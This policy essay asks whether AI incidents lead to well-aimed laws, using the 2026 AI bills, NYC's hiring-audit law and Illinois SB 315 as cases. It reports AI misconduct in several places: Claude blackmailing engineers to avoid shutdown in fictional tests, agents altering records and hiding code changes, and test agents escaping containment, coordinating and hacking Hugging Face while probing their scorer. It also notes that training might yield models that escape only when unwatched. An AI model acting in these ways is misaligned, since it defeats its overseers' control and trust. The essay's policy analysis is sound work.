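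They did not check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company would probably do next with a useful agent. There is some reason for optimism. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents to act safely and then to be more helpful. The researchers expected the helpfulness training to undo much of the safety training, but 84 percent of the safety gains survived.

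The August study's results are good evidence against a strong version of premise 3, although two of its three authors are affiliated with Anthropic and Claude models did both the correcting and the open-ended testing and judging. Developers can often correct a failure fairly broadly if they can describe it and have several different tests for it. A mid-sized disaster would at least give them a clear description of one failure.

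The premise is more convincing for failures that nobody knows how to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent slowly gaining control of its developer's servers might be a failure of both kinds.

### Could investigators find the cause?

Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, which threatened some of its users in 2023, is an early example of correction by patching. The writer Gwern later argued that constant patching had made the episode seem harmless. People laughed at the threats because they knew the chatbot could not carry them out, and every fix made the behavior look more like a minor bug. Gwern also thought that none of the patches had fixed anything fundamental, which is hard to check from outside. Microsoft explained at the time that very long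 chats could confuse the model and that it sometimes copied the user's tone, but, as Casper and colleagues noted, the company published no report on the decisions that led to the problem. Sydney is now more useful as an example of how people react to a near miss than as evidence about current models.

*Will there be warning shots?* claims that nobody could have fully explained an AI failure, because nobody can work out "exactly what went wrong" inside a model the way NASA's engineers did after the Apollo 1 fire. Its main example is that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases in which users suffered psychosis or died by suicide. The choice of example is supported by a result from a year later, when the automated researchers did worst on sycophancy.

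But NASA did not meet that standard either, because it found only a probable source for the fire. It didn't have to, because other facts about the cabin were worth knowing whichever wire had started the fire. Besides the pure oxygen, the cabin contained flammable materials, and the crew could not open the hatch until they had vented the pressure, using controls that were behind the fire. An AI developer might likewise learn which part of the training produced a failure without being able to explain every step inside the model.

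Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes an attempt to find out why Claude 4 took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to prevent its own shutdown. Models from many developers had behaved similarly. Anthropic considered several possible explanations, including that its behavioral training may have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or that the model may have generalized badly from something else it had learned. A company can test explanations like these by changing the training and checking whether the behavior changes.

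Anthropic then wrote new training data in which fictional AI characters in similar situations behaved well and explained their reasons. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the evaluation that included the blackmail. That result is impressive, but it covers only one evaluation. In a follow-up study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers tested agents in other simulated settings and found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. The blackmail score would not have revealed these failures, though they may have had quite different causes.

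The claim that AI failures cannot be diagnosed is too strong if diagnosis means finding the part of the training responsible. Experimenters can do this when they planted the bad data themselves. It is harder after a real accident, when nobody knows in advance which of millions of examples to suspect. The claim still seems about right if diagnosis means explaining the failure through the model's internal workings.

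### What different legal requirements would reward

Suppose that after the hospital deaths, the legislature requires every agent to pass a published test of whether it respects access rules in hospitals. The cheapest way to comply is to train the agent on situations like those in the test. The prompt injection result suggests the agent could then do very well on the test without behaving any better elsewhere. A law that fined developers each time an agent broke into medical records would have a similar effect, because it would give them no reason to check how the agent behaves in a bank.

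A better testing law would use several unpublished tests from different industries and cover agents as well as chatbots. Testers could also repeat the tests after later training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) includes this check in its definition of success, along with whether the behavior stops at once and whether the model keeps its abilities. Testers would also need access to records of the training data, because the cues come from that data. A developer could still pass by correcting the agent's behavior without knowing why it went wrong. If the tests were broad enough, that might not matter much for the failures they covered.

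A law could require developers to run an experiment to find the cause of a serious failure. The hospital developer would train one small agent with the score that counted finished tasks and another with a score that penalized getting around restrictions, then compare how often each agent got around them. If the first score was responsible, the developer would have to check every other agent it had trained that way, including those in its own research lab. That result would also make it hard for the developer to blame the old password. Small agents may not fail in the same way as large ones, so the comparison could miss the cause. The experiment would also cost money. An independent investigator should probably choose what to compare.

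The law should not require a complete explanation of every failure. Nobody can yet provide one for a large model, so the requirement would mostly reward developers for telling confident stories. Companies may also rely on AI agents to investigate failures, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor the agents notice. A developer should be able to report that it hasn't found the cause, but the report should have consequences. For example, the hospital developer might have to keep its agents away from passwords and access settings in every industry until it knew more.

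## The rules proposed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an OpenAI GPT model and another model the company had not yet released. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models.

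The Hugging Face breach did little harm. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the intruders got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models. This was far less serious than a mid-sized disaster, and legislators might have acted differently if people had died. But the breach is the fullest real test of the misdirection argument so far, because outsiders investigated it and lawmakers cited it in support of several bills.

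### What went wrong

The hack and the test environment's failure to contain the agent were both easy to see. OpenAI's first statements were mostly about the containment failure. According to CFO Dive, the company said the primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities, and it promised better containment, monitoring, access controls and evaluation practices. These measures would help people confine an agent or notice what it is doing, but they would not obviously make an agent less inclined to leave its test environment.

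METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on August 26. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, whereas early reports had said they were looking for the answers. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get information about the test, and in doing so went beyond what OpenAI had authorized.

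That is the underlying failure, and the hospital agent's was much the same. The hospital investigators traced the behavior to a training score, but METR's finding is about what the agents seemed to be pursuing. It does not establish what in their training made them pursue it that way.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that there was much of a failure in the agents. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says that by most accounts this was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had prompted the models to attack and had relaxed their normal restrictions, so the breach is weaker evidence about how they behave in ordinary work. But the objection to the agents' conduct is that they broke into Hugging Face, which was not the target they had been given.

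### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role, and cited the breach in their announcement. But as Virtualization & Cloud Review pointed out, the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. That is evidence against the concern, raised in Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The sponsors already had a bill and used the breach as an occasion to introduce it, much as Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs would predict.

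The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". After such an incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. Fines could reach \$2 million a day, or \$20 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order.

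It is unclear whether these provisions would have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, which would seem to leave out an unreleased model. The bill's text is probably a little broader. A company qualifies if it offers others a system that took more than \$100 million of computing to develop and earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI presumably qualifies through its older models. The shutdown duty then applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the bill defines covered technology only by the cost of computing.

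On that reading, OpenAI's unreleased model could count, and the case is easier to make because a released model was also involved. A court might instead apply the revenue test to each model separately. No model would then qualify in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. On either reading, a company that built powerful models only for its own use would not be covered by the law.

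The definition of a covered incident is the bigger obstacle. The event must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Because OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, the breach would probably not trigger the bill, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*.

The Kill Switch Act can also be read the opposite way. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, so the intrusion arguably took place outside the test even though the test was still running. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, "other" may well refer to structured testing without one, which would help OpenAI.

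Even if a court accepted that the intrusion happened outside the test, the intrusion would still have to fit one of the bill's categories. One requires ten deaths or \$100 million in economic damage, and nothing Hugging Face reported comes close. Another, which has no minimum harm, is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI's lawyers could cite Thierer's description, since the company did intend the agents to find and exploit weaknesses. But OpenAI hardly intended the agents to investigate its scorer, so METR's finding would help the government. The bill's examples of loss of control also include changing safety restrictions without authorization, which concerns a system's means more than its goals.

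The bill covers the invented hospital accident more clearly than the real one its sponsors cite. The hospital agent rewrote access rules without permission in a high-stakes setting while nobody was testing it. Even though only four people died, it would meet the bill's definition if its model had cost enough to develop.

There is a good reason to exclude tests. Developers put models in artificial situations to see, for example, whether they resist being switched off. If every bad result were a federal incident, officials would receive many reports about harmless experiments, and developers might run fewer tests. Excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test would avoid both problems. Homeland Security could not make that change itself, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year but gives it no such power over the definition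 of an incident.

A shutdown switch might not have helped in July. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's August report on the breach, but the company did not work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then Hugging Face had detected the activity and stopped it. OpenAI could presumably have shut down its own test at any point during the attack, but it did not know it needed to.

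Bill Gates's objection to a shutdown mechanism fits these facts well. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates wants policymakers to require monitoring instead. He added that AI systems do not yet seize computers and become impossible to shut down. That may be right about current models, but it is a weak reason not to prepare for later ones. A more serious problem with a shutdown mechanism is that a company can switch off only the computers it controls, so a copy of the model running elsewhere would keep running.

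#### A power that does not depend on the cause

The best argument for the bill is that a shutdown power is useful whatever went wrong, since investigators often can't fully explain an AI failure. In the hospital case, a working switch would have helped even if nobody had read the appendix. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, says in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of human control. In the terms defined earlier, the bill addresses control but not alignment.

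By August, the bill's supporters could also point to more than one incident. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization.

Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but he objects to the government doing it. He told Reason that officials were very unlikely to use such a law fast enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely to use it wrongly or create unforeseen problems. He is particularly worried about government control over a technology that carries speech, and fears that the law would become a "false baseline of safety".

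In June 2026, after learning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department placed export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. The order restricted only foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call. The government evidently could already take a model offline, which weakens the claim that the bill fills a gap. The order also cut off far more people than the government intended, which is the kind of mistake Thierer predicts.

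The government would not necessarily be safer without the Kill Switch Act, because officials who lack a power designed for the purpose may use one designed for something else. The bill lets a company ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, requires an answer within five days and allows an appeal to a federal court, although the order stays in force until someone overturns it.

The provisions most relevant to the underlying cause are those on evidence and investigation, rather than the switch. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and activity records. The department could also issue subpoenas and investigate. With that evidence, investigators might find out why agents had exceeded their instructions. But freedom-of-information laws would not cover nonpublic information that companies submitted,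 so other developers might never learn the reason.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it appeared well after the breach, which its sponsors cited as an example of how AI systems can launch cyberattacks without a human noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

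The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for how organizations find the AI agents on their networks, verify who built and runs them, monitor them in real time, and grant or withdraw their access. Gottheimer, whom Giella quotes at length, complains that agents are loose in American networks and that nobody can see them or tell who made them.

Better identification might have saved some time in July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but OpenAI took days to recognize its own models. It is less clear how identification would work on agents that have left the environment they were supposed to stay in, since an agent that stops following its instructions could also stop presenting its verified identity. Organizations could refuse every agent without an identity, which would help, but intruders usually get in without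 permission.

Real-time monitoring looks more useful. If OpenAI had applied such a standard to its test, somebody might have noticed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. But the institute does not regulate companies, so its standards would have force only if companies chose to follow them or another law required it. The standards also would not cover training, and of the four main proposals, this one stays closest to what people saw in July.

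### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Like that act, it predates the public news of the breach, since it grew out of a longer discussion draft from June. One late change may be a response to the breach. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said in a statement from Trahan's office that the breach was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

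The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have required a report of the breach, because its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no minimum harm and no exclusion for tests. A separate item, on models that deceive their developers, excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. However, the bill does not define loss of control, and the Canary essay calls for a definition that makes clear that an escape from a test environment counts.

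The 72 hours begin when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Under this rule, OpenAI would have reported the July incident at about the time of its public announcement. The duty to report would matter more after an escape that no victim noticed, because the public might otherwise never hear of it.

A reporting duty also gives developers a reason to train models not to try to escape, because patching the test environment may not be enough if every escape requires a federal report. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that this training could also produce a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching, and reports would fall in either case. The experiments on misbehavior that returns with the right cue suggest this concern is realistic.

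The essay also criticizes the bill for requiring incident reports without providing a way to investigate them. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but officials would have no power to demand documents. The Kill Switch Act has roughly the opposite weakness, since it would let officials demand documents about an incident that a company might not have to report.

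Outside reviewers would make up for some of this. Developers with more than \$50 million in revenue and at least \$1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual audit of their compliance. The framework would have to cover how the company decides to use a model internally. The largest developers, roughly five companies by the Canary essay's count, would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. That organization could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine internal use, and it would report at least every six months.

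What counts as adequate is generous. The standard in the FRONTIER Act is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. Let $V$ be the expected benefit, $p$ the chance of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would do. On a simple reading, a model passes if

$$V > pH.$$

As a hypothetical example, if a company expects \$200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost \$10 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. This test would be hard to apply in practice because the company would supply much of the evidence for $V$, and nobody has a good way to estimate $p$ or to put a price on human extinction.

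The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach caused far less harm than that, so the government would have needed evidence that harm on that scale was imminent.

The two July bills might also conflict. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this emergency power as the only way any federal official may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a separate shutdown power. A lawyer could reconcile the bills by arguing that the first power responds to a risk and the second to an incident that has already happened, but a company facing a shutdown order would surely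 argue that they conflict.

#### The November rework

In November, Trahan began to revise the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to develop new models with few people involved (recursive self-improvement). The disclosure and audit requirements go well beyond the visible failure, since nobody saw AI systems building their successors in July. But agents that exceed their authorization would be especially dangerous in that job because they could affect the training of the next model.

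The revision comes closer to addressing the cause, but it could lose the bill the support it needs to become law. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

#### Preemption

The original FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of premise 4, that a new federal rule could displace better ones. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's July summary lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

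Whether replacing state laws with the federal bill would increase catastrophic risk depends on which rules are stronger, and in several respects the federal bill goes further. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which favors outside auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But it wanted assurance that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would give developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the state laws lapsed immediately, developers would not have to meet either set of requirements in the meantime.

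A court could make such a gap permanent. According to the Canary essay, nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. If judges struck down the transparency rules, for example on free speech grounds, the states would still be unable to replace them. The essay says one added sentence would fix this.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a single national standard. He said that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small companies. His point about small companies has less force for the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers of very large models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes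 and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The bill divides authority in a similar way, though Fiefia opposes broad preemption.

On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the ban on state rules with a federal minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but that she had not released the full text. Her change would remove most of the danger that the federal law displaces stronger state laws, although courts would have to decide which of two differently worded laws protects people more.

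### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system built with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. The Standard reports that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

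This rule applies to development itself, not just hacking, in every industry, and its threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. It is closer to the halt that *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats as the standard for effective action. It also fits the remark that politicians who already want a ban could use a minor AI disaster to get one.

The proposed ban's definitions may be harder to apply than its aim suggests. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already got into secured systems without authorization in July, and few people would call them superintelligent. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban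 would cover some existing systems, but if a system had to meet all of them, developers could argue at length that theirs did not meet one.

The pause could also make it harder to correct flaws in existing models. Chen and colleagues made ten common failures rarer by fine-tuning models. If the ban on modification has no exception for safety work, a developer that discovered dangerous behavior in a large model during the pause could withdraw the model but not train the behavior away. And the pause would apply only to American developers. Thierer made that objection to the much milder Kill Switch Act, and it is stronger against a law that stops training.

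### The four proposals compared

The answers below concern the underlying failure in July, which was that agents acted beyond their authorization.

| Proposal | Would it have prevented the breach? | Does it reach the same cause in other domains? | Does it apply to training and internal use? | Would it work on more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, since OpenAI did not know it had something to switch off | It limits the damage in any industry but leaves the cause | Some internal use, but not training and perhaps not tests | Only if the system cannot evade or outrun the switch |
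| Stop Rogue AI Act | Probably not, though monitoring might have revealed it sooner | It helps organizations that adopt the standards to notice agents | Internal use if developers adopt the standards, but not training | Poorly, if agents can hide |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Perhaps, if auditors had found the weakness first | Yes, as far as auditors look for the cause | Internal use directly, and training mainly through audits | Better, because reviewers must keep their methods current |
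| FRONTIER Act, November rework | Perhaps, for the same reason | Yes, with wider incident reporting | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models | Better still, if the final text matches the outline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In part, because a released model was also involved | Yes, while the pause lasts | Yes | Yes, if the definitions hold and other countries follow |

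The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but not lower it. As training methods become more efficient, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, where the law would not apply. The Canary essay proposes reversing the rule so that officials can lower the threshold.

The proposals do worst in the column about the breach itself. Rules written after a disaster usually do well there, but none of these four clearly would have prevented this one. No main provision orders developers to seal their test environments, the nearest equivalent of banning agents from hospitals. This is evidence against the simple form of premise 2. Two of the proposals existed in some form before anyone outside the companies knew of the breach, and the ban reflects a much older worry.

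Crowell & Moring mention two bills that more clearly target the visible harm, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Their effect might be broader, though. American oil law made companies pay for spills from wells as well as tankers, and liability for hacking might similarly lead a developer to investigate why its agents exceed their instructions. Developers would have less incentive to investigate agents that did so without hacking anyone.

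None of the proposals deals directly with how developers score agents during training. The ban would stop most large training runs, whether their scoring is good or bad. An outside assessor under the FRONTIER Act could examine the scoring and recommend changes, which is the closest any of the bills comes to the appendix in the hospital case.

### What had become law by December

None of the four had become law by the start of December 2026, about nineteen weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In September, the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a separate bill that would also have required a shutdown mechanism, according to Giella. The White House accord that large AI companies signed that month is voluntary. No federal law preempts state AI laws either. The main attempts to preempt them so far have been an executive order,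 a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

So far, the breach is stronger evidence against premise 1, that a disaster produces new rules, than for premise 2. But it was a small event, and Congress may still act on it. Lieu wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, when he will become chair of the House Democratic caucus. Moran, his Republican cosponsor, will help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response.

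Committee boundaries may be an obstacle here, as they would be in the hospital case. The Kill Switch Act went to the Homeland Security Committee, the FRONTIER Act to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, and the House version of the ban to Oversight and Government Reform. A single AI panel could consider them together, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

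The public may also be thinking about data centers rather than the breach. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and construction permits that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centers cause. Protecting customers is a reasonable aim for legislation, but it has no connection with the breach. Because data centers are even more visible than a hack, they could take up some of Congress's limited time.

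The most direct response to the underlying failure came from OpenAI. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI had tested for the tendency behind the breach and shelved the launch over the result, though no new law required it to. This is evidence against the worry, because it suggests that a company can respond to a warning by doing more than improving its test environment.

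OpenAI can also reverse that decision whenever it likes, and another company might decide differently. Shelving a public release does not by itself stop the developer's own researchers from using the model, and one of the models in the July attack had not been released either. If GPT-6.1 Astra broke out of a test, the FRONTIER Act would probably give OpenAI 72 hours to tell the government, but under the Kill Switch Act the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

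## Compliance on paper and a false sense of security

If one of these bills becomes law and every company obeys it, catastrophic AI risk might still stay the same, because a company can often satisfy a safety rule without making its systems safer. The risk might even rise if people conclude from the paperwork that someone has dealt with it.

### Theater, fraud and honest failure

*Compliance theater* is activity that satisfies a rule's wording and produces records of safety without making anything safer. Suppose a law passed after the hospital deaths requires developers to test whether their agents get around restrictions and to file a report. A company that runs 50 tests and reports 500 commits fraud. A second company runs all 500, but on machines with no stray passwords, where an agent has almost no way around a restriction. This is theater, because the report is accurate but the tests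 make nobody safer. A third company complies honestly, but its efforts don't work. It leaves passwords on its test machines, catches its agents using them and retrains the agents, but finds a year later that they still misbehave in banks.

Prosecutors can punish the company that fabricated 450 tests. The company that ran easy tests complied with the law, so prosecutors can't act against it and legislators would have to change the requirements. The conscientious company needs better research. The three companies' reports may look much the same from outside, and the people who designed the easy tests may sincerely believe in them.

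Safety theater arises because regulators cannot observe safety directly, especially safety from an event that has never happened. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. After twenty years, the more dangerous developer has an 82 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 98 percent for the safer one. A regulator who relied on these records would learn almost nothing about which developer was safer before a catastrophe occurred.

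The regulator asks for things it can check, such as a written plan or a signed set of test results. Companies respond by hiring people who are good at producing these documents and promoting those people when inspections go smoothly. A small safety team with a filing deadline will probably finish the report before it looks for new failures. After a few years, the company may be much better at writing reports than at making its systems safe.

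Paperwork can still be useful if somebody reads it and acts on it, as with the near-miss reports that pilots send to NASA. Whether anybody would do the same with documents about AI is partly an empirical question, and New York City has been running something close to a test of it since 2023.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law relies on outside audits and published documents, as many AI safety proposals do, although it addresses discrimination and was not a response to a disaster.

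The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.8, which just meets the 80 percent guideline in federal employment policy. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.5 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

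For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

Those numbers don't establish how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

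Employers also seem to have published selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer's lawyer might well recommend breaking the city's law rather than publishing a low ratio, because the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or attract a federal investigation, while the city's penalty for a violation is at most \$1,500 a day.

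By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits that employers did publish, and judged them inadequate for assessing bias. One problem was missing data about applicants. Suppose that in the example above, the tool had also rejected 20 women who left the question about their sex blank. Counting them would lower the rate for women to 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool, and an employer could comply with either.

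The city's own inspections were superficial too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review of the law's first two years by the state comptroller, whose office audits public agencies. City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department had received very few complaints, which officials could easily have taken as a good sign, but it had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked.

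Not all of this was compliance for show. An employer that ignored the law, or was never covered by it, produced no records suggesting that its tools were safe. The thin audits come closer, and so do the inspections, because a regulator that passes 31 of 32 audits without looking hard also produces reassuring records. The law did have some effect, since one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, though that may or may not be an improvement. According to *Null Compliance*, it is impossible to tell from the published documents whether the law has reduced discrimination.

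### What an audit in Illinois could establish

Illinois has since passed the first American law requiring outside audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate in May 2026. The governor signed the bill in early July, a few days before the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot have been a reaction to the breach.

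The drafters of the Illinois law avoided New York City's largest problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit duty falls on developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A company has much less room to argue about those two numbers than about how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

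From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does if they are, and how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering. Every year, an auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this assessment includes whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

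Such an audit could catch a company that promised to test a model before release and didn't, which is otherwise very hard to detect from outside. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as one from documenting a process to demonstrating that it operates as intended, but a process that operates as intended can still be the wrong one.

Suppose the hospital developer promises in its framework to run 200 tests of whether an agent gets around restrictions, and to hold back any agent that does so in more than 5 percent of them. The auditor confirms that the company ran the 200 tests and the agent failed 3 percent, and correctly reports substantial compliance. The auditor does not have to judge whether 5 percent was a sensible limit, whether the tests resembled hospital work or whether the agent could tell that it was being tested. The framework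 might not mention the training score that counts finished tasks, in which case the auditor would have no deviation to report.

An auditor with the technical expertise that the law demands might notice all this anyway. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national, international and industry best practices, and if those practices become specific enough, an auditor could compare the tests with them. Because the company has to publish the framework, anyone can criticize the 5 percent limit. But the law doesn't require an outsider's opinion on whether the precautions are adequate, as the FRONTIER Act would for the very largest developers.

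Readers of the audit will also see less than the auditor did, because the developer redacts both the report it publishes, which comes with a summary, and the copy it sends to the state. The developer also pays the auditor and may forbid it to copy documents or take notes. Latham & Watkins expect there to be few good auditors at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often have no experience of formal audits.

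Two other provisions might do more than the audit to prevent compliance that exists only on paper. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every quarter, so the law covers the eight months in which a model works inside the company before release. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious public danger. An engineer who knows that the 200 tests are easy is a better source on that than any document the company files.

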